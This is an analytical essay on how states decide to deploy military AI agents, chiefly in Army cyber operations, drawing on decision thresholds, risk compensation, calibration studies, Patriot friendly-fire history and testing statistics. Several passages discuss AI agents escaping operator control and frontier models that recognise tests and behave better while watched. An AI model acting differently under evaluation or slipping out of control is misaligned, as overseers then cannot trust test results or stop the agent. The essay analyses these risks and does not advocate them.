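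There is no public evidence that Eubank's board uses such numbers, and the board would struggle to estimate them. The rule is most useful for working out what a decision-maker must believe to justify deployment. It leaves out several factors that can change whether deployment makes sense.

A state needs less confidence to keep a system if removing it would bring a loss. Suppose that a state already relies on the system in the main example and would lose 20 by removing it. Keeping the system is worth 100*p* − 90 on average, so the state does better to keep it if that is more than −20, meaning *p* is above 0.70. An agency that would refuse a new system at 0.85 would keep an old one at 0.75, and could do so without deceiving itself. A system can therefore stay in use on evidence that would never have got it approved.

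The state may also count only its own losses. If half of the loss of 90 falls on foreigners whose hospital the agent has disabled, a state that ignores them will use a loss of 45, which lowers its threshold to about 0.82. At a confidence of 0.85 it would deploy and expect to gain, although the expected result for everyone combined would be −5.

A single figure for *L* doesn't show how much losses can vary. An agent that escapes control might scan the wrong server, or it might shut down a power station. A government that could survive many small failures but not one large one has reason to require more confidence than the rule does. Using many copies of a model increases the risk of a large failure, because a flaw that leads one copy to misread an order may lead the others to do the same. Human analysts also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one at once.

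Finally, waiting can be valuable if the state uses the time to learn. Suppose officials think the true chance of keeping control is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.85. Deploying now has an expected value of zero, since it is worth +5 in the first case and −5 in the second. If a month of testing could show which figure is correct, they would deploy only after a good result, for an expected value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The test is therefore worth up to 2.5 to them. Real tests are rarely so conclusive, and a rival may take advantage of the delay, but a state can often wait, and a rule that compares only "deploy" with "never deploy" leaves out that option.

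### Can better safety measures increase risk?

If a state deploys an AI system only when it is confident enough, anything that makes the system safer will encourage the state to deploy it more widely. Some researchers argue that this extra use can cancel the safety benefit or even raise the total risk, an effect they call risk compensation. For example, a driver may go faster because he is wearing a seat belt.

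The argument rests on a trade-off between safety and performance, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models as a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, and adding safety lowers its performance by the same amount. The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both sides equally. Cutting safety therefore raises a state's chance of winning, but also the chance that its victory ends in disaster.

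Suppose researchers then discover how to make the technology safer at any given level of performance. A state could use the discovery to reduce risk at the same performance, or to improve performance at the same risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of the model that lets users explore when each happens. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can use up the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

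Risk could even rise. Suppose a state can use an agent with or without human approval of each action, and a failure does the state 90 units of harm either way.

| Use of the agent | Gain if control holds | Chance of failure | Average result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| With approval | 3 | 2% | +1.1 |
| Without approval, before the safety improvement | 12 | 20% | −8.4 |
| Without approval, after the safety improvement | 12 | 8% | +3.8 |

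Before the improvement, the state requires human approval and runs a 2 percent risk of failure. Afterwards, it does better on average without human approval, so it drops the requirement and runs an 8 percent risk. Failures are now four times as likely, even though the technology is safer and the state has judged the odds correctly.

This outcome may still be good for the state, whose average result has improved by about 2.7. But suppose that each failure also does 90 of damage to other countries. Their expected loss then rises from 1.8 to 7.2, an increase twice as large as the state's gain. Risk compensation is therefore most worrying when failures harm outsiders, or when the state also overestimates how much safer the system has become.

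The effect depends on the state having been careful beforehand. If fear of a rival had already led it to drop human approval when the risk was 20 percent, the same improvement would cut the risk to 8 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) presents a model with a similar result, in which risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety measures when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety improvements always reduce risk if developers already operate at a "performance boundary", where more performance would cost too much. A large enough improvement can also reduce risk even if the state was careful beforehand. If the chance of failure without approval fell to 1 percent in the example, the state would still drop approval, but the total risk would be lower than the original 2 percent.

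Researchers who work on these models do not expect safety work to increase overall risk often. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In its version of the model, risk increases only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. In the example above, risk increases because the state has only two choices, which differ greatly in risk. Some military decisions may be like that. Removing the requirement for human approval is a large step, and a commander may have no intermediate option that saves her much time.

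*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a newer model of competing AI companies, also suggests that safety work reduces risk overall, even though companies offset part of the benefit by racing harder. In the baseline case, they devote 50 percent of their resources to research. If safety work becomes 25 percent more effective, they raise this to 61 percent, but the shared risk still falls, to 66 percent. If safety work becomes 25 percent less effective, they devote 95 percent to research, and the risk reaches 89 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and armies have different incentives from companies. But they are a reason not to assume that worse safety would make anyone more careful.

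Extra resources can also increase or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), another model of competing developers, finds that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. Eubank says the Army will never have enough computing power, so his command will have to choose between running more tests and running more agents.

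Risk compensation could matter for Task Force Lexington, because the command limits its use of the agents and has said it will relax those limits as they improve. By contrast, the Army already wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work with minimal oversight, so making that agent more obedient would probably reduce the risk without encouraging much wider use, unless the Army is delaying deployment because it doubts the agent's safety.

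### Three routes to deployment

A state may deploy an AI system because its confidence is justified, because it is overconfident, or because it decides to go ahead despite its doubts. For example, three states might share a threshold for deployment of a 0.90 chance of keeping control. The first believes its chance is 0.95, and the evidence supports that figure. The second also believes its chance is 0.95, but its evidence supports only 0.85. The third correctly believes its chance is 0.85 but deploys anyway because it thinks waiting would be worse. All three might announce the decision in the same words.

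An investigator cannot tell from the result of a single operation which route a state took. The state with justified confidence will still lose control in one operation out of twenty, and the overconfident state will keep control in seventeen of twenty. The investigator would need to know what officials believed when they decided and what evidence they had.

Overconfidence is a particular danger with agents that seem to work well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that developers have strong incentives to avoid systems that misbehave, since an agent that ignores instructions isn't much use. It therefore focuses less on obviously unreliable agents than on agents that behave well enough to be attractive but would seek power in ways nobody intended. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary faults. A stepwise process like the Army's will reject agents that fail while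 someone is watching, but alongside good ones it may pass some whose faults appear only in conditions the supervisors never tried.

The first nuclear test is a precedent for going ahead despite known doubts. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists found that ignition was improbable but remained worried until after the test, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The government went ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. It had already heard the warning, so better information about the danger might not have changed its decision, but better information about Germany might have.

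People behave similarly in a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The paper concludes that competition can make a risk seem worth taking even to people who do not underestimate it. A simplified game is limited evidence about how generals behave, but it supports treating knowingly accepting a risk as a separate cause from underestimating it.

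The Army's statements reflect more than one route to deployment. Eubank appeals to evidence when he says his agents have not strayed. Pugh, speaking on the same panel in October, said the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". He may have meant that the fears are exaggerated, or that the Army should go ahead even if they are justified. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a senior officer responsible for the Army's networks, gave a reason that does not depend on the agents' reliability. He said in TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* that adversaries work at machine speed and "we must catch up". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Garrett calls a "wartime mandate", pushes commanders in the same direction.

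A bad test result would affect the three states differently. If it gave the overconfident state good reason to lower its estimate from 0.95 to 0.85, that state should stop, and better testing would have solved the problem. The state that already believed 0.85 would learn nothing from the same test. To change its decision, someone would have to reduce the harm a failure could do or convince the state that it could safely wait.

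## Do states overestimate their control, or underestimate it?

States can overestimate or underestimate their control, and nobody has measured which error is more common with AI agents. To measure this, a researcher would need to know how confident officials were before each deployment and how often the agents then followed their orders, and governments publish neither. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how officials and soldiers make judgments under uncertainty, reviews of accidents with older automated weapons, and arguments about how military organisations behave.

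This evidence supports overestimation more strongly, but partly because overestimation is easier to observe. When officials trust a system too much, it can cause an accident, which usually leads to an inquiry. Nobody holds an inquiry when officials wrongly refuse to use a useful system. That mistake can be just as serious, as it would be in the earlier example for a state that held back when its true chance of control was 0.95.

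### How well officials judge uncertainty

National security officials tend to be far too sure of themselves, at least when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and in most cohorts over 90 percent took part. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This gave Friedman 63,130 judgements to check against the facts.

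When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the estimates and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They did know something, because the statements they thought likelier were more often true, but their excessive certainty cancelled the benefit. For example, saying "90 percent" about statements that are true 57 percent of the time gives a score of

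0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35,

whereas saying "57 percent" about the same statements gives about 0.25.

These officials would not necessarily overestimate their control of an AI agent, because their estimates were too extreme in both directions. When they gave a statement a 10 percent chance of being true, it was true 32 percent of the time, so an official who thinks an agent has only a 10 percent chance of obeying may well be too pessimistic.

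Another of Friedman's results points more clearly towards overestimation. He asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true, and others how likely its opposite was, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110 percent. The officials leaned towards believing whichever claim they read. A review board that asks how likely an agent is to stay within its orders may therefore end up more confident than a board that asks how likely it is to break them. Nobody seems to have tried this with questions about AI, though the experiment would be easy to run.

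The study's main weakness is that the officials were answering a survey, with nothing at stake and little time to think. Friedman accepts this and treats the answers as evidence of their intuitions. He argues that intuitions still matter because they anchor later analysis and because officials often have to decide under time pressure. But the studies of real analytic work that he cites had mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time.

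Training can also reduce the bias. Some of Friedman's participants first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, although they would still have done better by answering "50 percent" every time.

### Trust in a machine's advice

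Even if senior officials judge a system correctly when they approve it, the people who supervise it may come to rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which might be wrong, and could change their answer.

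How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. If they are right, an organisation's staff could become more likely to over-trust AI as they first get used to it, and less likely only once they know it well.

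However, the curve is weaker evidence of error than it looks. The rate of switching measures how much people rely on AI, not how often they rely on it wrongly, since someone who drops a wrong answer for correct advice is right to do so. The participants were also ordinary members of the public.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed both problems in *What is Human in Judgment* by running the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates many of its future officers, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8 percent of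 the time and the public about 18 percent.

The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how much either group distrusted the AI. They seem to include rounds in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to reject, because the number of trials counted is about the same as the number of easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also point out that people may keep an answer because they trust themselves, without distrusting the AI.

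Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made little difference to the public. It makes sense to rely on such a description as long as it is true. But an officer who has learned to trust test reports will also trust mistaken ones, so training operators doesn't protect a military whose testing is poor.

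The comparison is also limited because the surveys were three years apart, the cadets were students, and their sample contained many more men. A 12-minute survey also can't show what happens when someone supervises the same system for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore watch an agent less closely after it has behaved well for six months than they did in its first week.

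### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case of excessive trust in automation involves the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. Crews can require a person to order each launch, or let the system fire by itself unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The second was an American jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

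A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot system a "substantial success" because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But according to Breaking Defense, two of its 11 launches hit allied aircraft. If each launch counts as one use, control failed in 18 percent of uses, but 11 launches are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely.

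The board criticised how much the Army had left to the software. The operating protocol was "largely automatic" and crews had been "trained to trust the system's software", according to a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, and crews had many more friendly aircraft to worry about. The board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly and that Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported.

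Other reviewers looked at the crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. At his request, a team from the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to make crews more vigilant, concluded that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", in which the software makes the decision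 even though a person is still there.

Hawley (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so it would be unfair to blame them entirely on the operators' psychology. The Army chose the automatic settings and trained its crews to accept them, so a soldier who trusted the software was doing what the Army had taught him. This makes the case better evidence about states than an experiment on individuals would be.

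It is less clear that the Army was overconfident out of ignorance. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the problem behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and was "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Some people in the Army knew that the system had trouble identifying aircraft. That knowledge either did not reach the officials who set the rules or did not change their minds, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

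### Why clean tests mislead

Testing is meant to replace intuition with evidence, but even a perfect test result supports less confidence than most people would expect. Suppose that an agent breaks its orders with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* is 1 percent, the agent has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials. A tester who sees 300 clean trials can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, with the usual 95 percent confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the tester can't conclude that from these trials.

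A failure rate of 1 percent sounds small until a military uses the agent often. Over 100 operations, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Testers would need about 5,800 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any failure in 100 operations is below 5 percent. Eubank's statement that none of the Army's agents have strayed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks they have done and how many of those gave them an opportunity to stray.

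The calculation also assumes that each trial provides new information. If the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios repeated thirty times, and the agent does the same thing each time it meets a scenario, the testers have in effect run only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

Tests can also differ from operations in ways that nobody thinks to check. In the 1991 Gulf War, the computer in a Patriot battery tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart, a fault that short tests would not have revealed. Specialists knew about it and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Crews did, and an Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software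 contribute to such accidents. He cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Testing frontier models poses a problem that missile software never did, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In experiments published since 2025, leading models have distinguished test scenarios from ordinary use much better than chance, and developers have reported cases in which a model's reasoning included the observation that a situation looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate its safety.

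An agent that recognises tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose it recognises 200 of its 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it would behave in the field, and 100 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, whereas 300 would rule out rates above about 1 percent. If it recognises all 300, the test shows only that it can behave well when it has a reason to. Testers usually don't know how many trials the agent recognised, since it may notice a test without saying so.

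Tests can also lead states to underestimate their control. Evaluators often build scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, because ordinary tasks would take too long to reveal a rare fault. An agent that fails one such scenario in ten might fail far less often in routine work, so an official who used that rate to forecast operations would expect too many failures.

### Pressures inside organisations

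Officials see test results only after other people have chosen which systems and results to show them, and this selection tends to make the chosen systems look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten companies each offer the Army an agent that obeys its orders 90 percent of the time, and the Army will buy any agent that passes 20 trials without a failure. Each agent has only a 12 percent chance of passing (0.9²⁰), but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 73 percent. If one does, the Army will have an agent with a perfect test record that fails in one operation out of ten, even though everyone involved was honest. The problem grows with the number of candidates, and Project Griffin had more than a hundred.

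Selection can also lead a state to reject good systems. An agent that obeys 99 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in the same 20 trials. If the state rejects that agent, it is unlikely to discover the mistake because it never uses the agent. During operations, however, it will discover the faults of the agent it bought.

Dependence on vendors makes the problem harder to correct. A developer knows how it trained a model and which faults it saw in the process, while the military that buys the model may know only what the developer has told it. The developer also has a commercial reason to emphasise good results. Vendors don't always inflate a state's confidence, though. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the more cautious party. But a state that can't check for itself has no good way of knowing whether a particular warning or reassurance is correct.

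Secrecy keeps out people who might notice a mistake. The public can read only a summary of the Defense Science Board's report on Patriot, because the full version is classified. If a secret cyber tool fails, even officials in another agency may never find out. Friedman notes that most national security organisations don't systematically track how accurate their judgements are, and that people who get no feedback easily develop an illusion of skill.

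Career incentives probably push the same way. A programme manager can point to a system she delivered on time, and may have changed jobs before its faults appear. If she delays the system for six more months of testing and it then works, she will struggle to show that the delay achieved anything. These incentives plausibly exist in many large organisations, but the studies and reviews discussed here don't measure how much they affect military decisions about AI. A commander who expects to be blamed for an accident has the opposite incentive, and may demand more evidence than the system's intended use requires.

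### The case that militaries are too cautious

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives reasons to think that states will often trust AI too little. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that militaries want their weapons to work and want to keep control of them. They test new systems strictly, and the fear that they cannot fully validate AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Leaders also dislike giving up choices in a crisis, so they have little reason to let a machine decide whether to escalate.

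Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to change as it develops. At first enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do, and people rely on it too much. Disappointments and accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust it less than they should even as it improves. With more experience, expectations eventually match performance. He acknowledges that not every technology follows this order, since some have skipped the early hype.

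His historical example of a trust gap is the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, and research suggests that the delay in adopting the newer rifles hurt the army's performance. He also cites survey research from almost a decade ago in which soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

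In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, a mistake sometimes cited as a deadlier example of distrust in machines. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Ding cites the same disaster to support his argument about how militaries acquire software, so the crew's distrust may be only part of the explanation. Distrust can also save lives when the machine is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw his warning system show an American nuclear attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction.

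Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its warning or its response. This could explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might also find automation tempting.

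The argument is about how much risk a state will accept, not how accurately it estimates the risk. A vulnerable state might automate its nuclear forces while correctly believing that the machines are unreliable. The prediction also applies poorly to cyber operations. A government that refuses to give AI any role in a nuclear launch may let an agent search an enemy's email, because it thinks it could survive a mistake. Horowitz himself says there is not yet enough evidence to show how AI will affect nuclear stability.

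China offers some evidence of caution from outside NATO. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles that year and found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and AI systems they could not trust. These writers do not set policy, and some may have been arguing for more research money, but their doubts show that distrust of military AI is not limited to democracies. Horowitz thinks authoritarian governments might still embrace AI more than democracies do, because they have reason to fear disloyal soldiers and machines could let them rely on fewer people.

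Some American officials think the US military has used AI too little. Rey's "we must catch up" implies this, as does Pugh's warning against letting "potential fears" hold the Army back. They may be right, but slow adoption doesn't prove that anyone underestimated how well they could control AI. An army may lack the computing power, money or legal basis for what it wants to do, or may reasonably judge that a tool is not worth the trouble. Both officials also have networks to defend and programmes to promote, which may influence their view. Better evidence would be a list of tools that tested well, were rejected by officials as unsafe, and later worked safely elsewhere, but no government appears to have published one.

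### Which error is likelier, and when

Findings about individuals apply only partly to states, because many people influence a state's confidence before anyone acts on it. Groups sometimes correct their members' mistakes, particularly when the members hold diverse views. Friedman notes that groups can also repeat or magnify those mistakes, and that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. The underconfident Canadian forecasts suggest that professional intelligence work can remove the overconfidence seen in surveys, or even reverse it.

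Whether this happens with an AI agent depends on whether the people involved check different things. If a tester, a lawyer and a general each examine their own evidence, one may catch what another missed. If the lawyer and the general both rely on the tester's summary, their approvals add no assurance to the tester's. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation can also build over-trust into its procedures. If the rules require operators to accept an AI system's output, choosing operators who are less prone to automation bias will make little difference.

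States are most likely to overestimate their control when a system usually works, its failures are hard to see, and the people who approve it depend on the people who built it. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are excited enough about a technology to deploy it but it still has serious reliability problems. States are more likely to underestimate their control when a single failure would be catastrophic and memorable, when the system is unfamiliar, or when an accident has recently frightened people. The AI incidents of 2026 could have that effect on some governments.

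A state can overestimate its control over one system while underestimating its control over another. It might keep a reliable warning system out of its nuclear forces while its cyber command lets an unreliable agent operate freely in foreign networks. Such an agent meets most of the conditions for overestimation. It can succeed many times before it fails, its operators may not see what it does on an enemy's machines, and secrecy hides many of its mistakes from outsiders. Experience might eventually correct the state's confidence, but only if the system stays the same for long enough. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a command may have already replaced a model by the time supervisors learn when to distrust it.

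## Why is control hard to keep in cyber operations?

Cyber operations are hard to control because they take place on computers that belong to other people. Attackers know only part of the network they enter, civilians often use it too, and attackers may have to stay silent to avoid discovery. Governments still have reason to try AI agents early in cyber operations, because the consequences of failure usually look small.

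### Why failure looks cheap

If a hacking tool fails, no pilot is killed and no soldier is captured. The state may also escape blame. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) distinguishes between hiding who carried out an operation and hiding the operation itself. Both make escalation less likely and limit harm to the state's reputation. Hacking is also cheaper than force because the attacker uses the victim's own systems to do the damage.

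Officials may also expect the damage to be reversible. Engineers need years to rebuild a bombed power station, but they can switch one back on in hours if hackers have only turned it off. In December 2015, Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, cut off power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and the energy companies restored it within six hours.

The hackers had planned a longer outage. They had deleted data on the companies' computers to delay the repair, but the Soviet-era equipment still had manual controls. Whether damage can be undone often depends on the victim's backups and spare equipment, which the attacker doesn't choose and may not know about.

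All this lowers the deployment threshold, because a state needs less confidence in control when it expects a failure to do little harm. Suppose an official expects a gain of 10 if control holds and a loss of 10 if it fails. Her threshold is 10/20, or 0.50. If she correctly puts the chance of keeping control at 0.70, she expects an average gain of 4 and deploys. But if a failure would really cause a loss of 90, her threshold should have been 0.90, and deploying leads to an average loss of 20.

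### The exemption from the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover cyber operations. Its latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), contained a similar exemption by 2017 at the latest.

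For weapons it does cover, the directive imposes several requirements that would matter for an AI agent:

- Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them.
- A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off.
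- A weapon that can't keep an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator what to do.

The directive doesn't require an attack agent to meet any of these. The last would be especially hard for an agent that is supposed to avoid contacting its operators.

The exemption treats a scanner the same as an agent that can disable an enemy's air defences. There is a reasonable case for treating cyber tools separately, because military networks run too many automated programs for three senior officials to review each one. The law of war still applies to all these tools, and the Pentagon may have other rules for offensive cyber operations. Much of this policy is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rules are as demanding.

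In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for clearer definitions, pointing out that AI agents that plan and carry out many steps don't fit neatly into the existing categories. The deadline passed in September at the latest, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Unless it has issued one quietly, the cyber exemption still stands.

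### Why operators lose control

To reach a military server, an agent may have to pass through computers that belong to a university or a small business, whereas a missile can fly over a town without touching it. Some of these computers may be in the attacker's own country. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, co-founder of the AI security company Abundant, asking whether an agent might go through an American water utility because the enemy was operating from there "and take that down too?" Civilians also use much of the same software as armies, so a program that can break into the target can often break into many other computers.

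Attackers also have incomplete knowledge of their targets. Before Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, hackers disabled computers at the election commission but overlooked its backups, and the commission restored service before the vote. In December 2016, Sandworm attacked Kyiv's power grid with software that could in theory have caused lasting damage. The group had misunderstood how the equipment handled network addresses, so that part of the attack failed, and power was back in 75 minutes.

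Those two mistakes made the attacks weaker than planned, but similar ignorance could make another attack stronger. An attacker who disables a server without knowing that a hospital depends on it may shut down the hospital. Rehearsals help only to a limited extent, because a practice network contains only what the attackers already know about the real one.

The risk of error also grows with each device an agent has to interpret. If the agent has a 98 percent chance of interpreting each device correctly, and errors are independent, its chance of making no errors on a route with 20 devices is about 67 percent (0.98²⁰).

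An operator has to communicate with an agent to supervise it, and defenders may detect any of those messages. Suppose each contact carries a 1 percent risk of discovery. An agent that checks in every six hours has about a 4 percent chance of being discovered in a day. If it checks in every hour, the chance rises to about 21 percent.

Checking in less often has its own risk, because the operator responds to errors later. If contact comes every six hours, she will learn of an error three hours after it happens, on average. If she can't decide what to do before the contact ends, her order to stop has to wait another six hours. An agent that can do serious harm in ten minutes is beyond her control for most of the day, even if it would obey an order as soon as it arrived.

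Some of the most valuable targets are on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside. An agent inside one may be unable to receive orders. Its operators can choose when to send it in and build in limits beforehand, but they cannot supervise what it does there.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against each other. Speed is the time from starting work on an operation to producing an effect. Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control covers both the system the attackers have broken into and the effects they produce through it.

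According to Maschmeyer, a cyber operation can maximise at most two of speed, damage and control, and improving one tends to worsen the others. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and so makes more mistakes. One who wants to do more damage needs deeper access or more victims, which gives more people a chance to discover the intrusion. Staying in control usually means working slowly and limiting the damage.

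Control here means control over an operation's effects, which is broader than technical control of an AI agent. Operators could lose it if an agent followed every order but the target responded in a way nobody expected. They would also lose it if the agent disobeyed, so the trilemma covers both problems.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, all linked to Russia. He interviewed Ukrainian experts and studied leaked documents and technical reports.

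| Operation | Preparation | Result | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Service restored within 20 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power restored within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power restored within 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Widespread destruction of data, including unintended victims | Significant |
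| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small disruption, with controlled spread | Negligible |

The last two rows make the most useful comparison because Maschmeyer attributes both operations to Sandworm. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and stayed under control, but it achieved almost nothing. Of the five operations, only NotPetya had a significant strategic effect, but it also caused the most unintended damage. A government that cares only about results might conclude that control is not worth the effort.

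Five operations by one country are limited evidence for a general law. Maschmeyer chose them as a hard test of his theory because Russia has skilled hackers and knows Ukraine's language and technology well. If the trade-offs limited Russia there, they would probably limit most states elsewhere. But the cases are not fully independent, because the 31 months counted for the second power-grid attack include the 19 spent on the first. The second attack also counts as more intense than the first because of the damage it could have done, although it caused a shorter outage.

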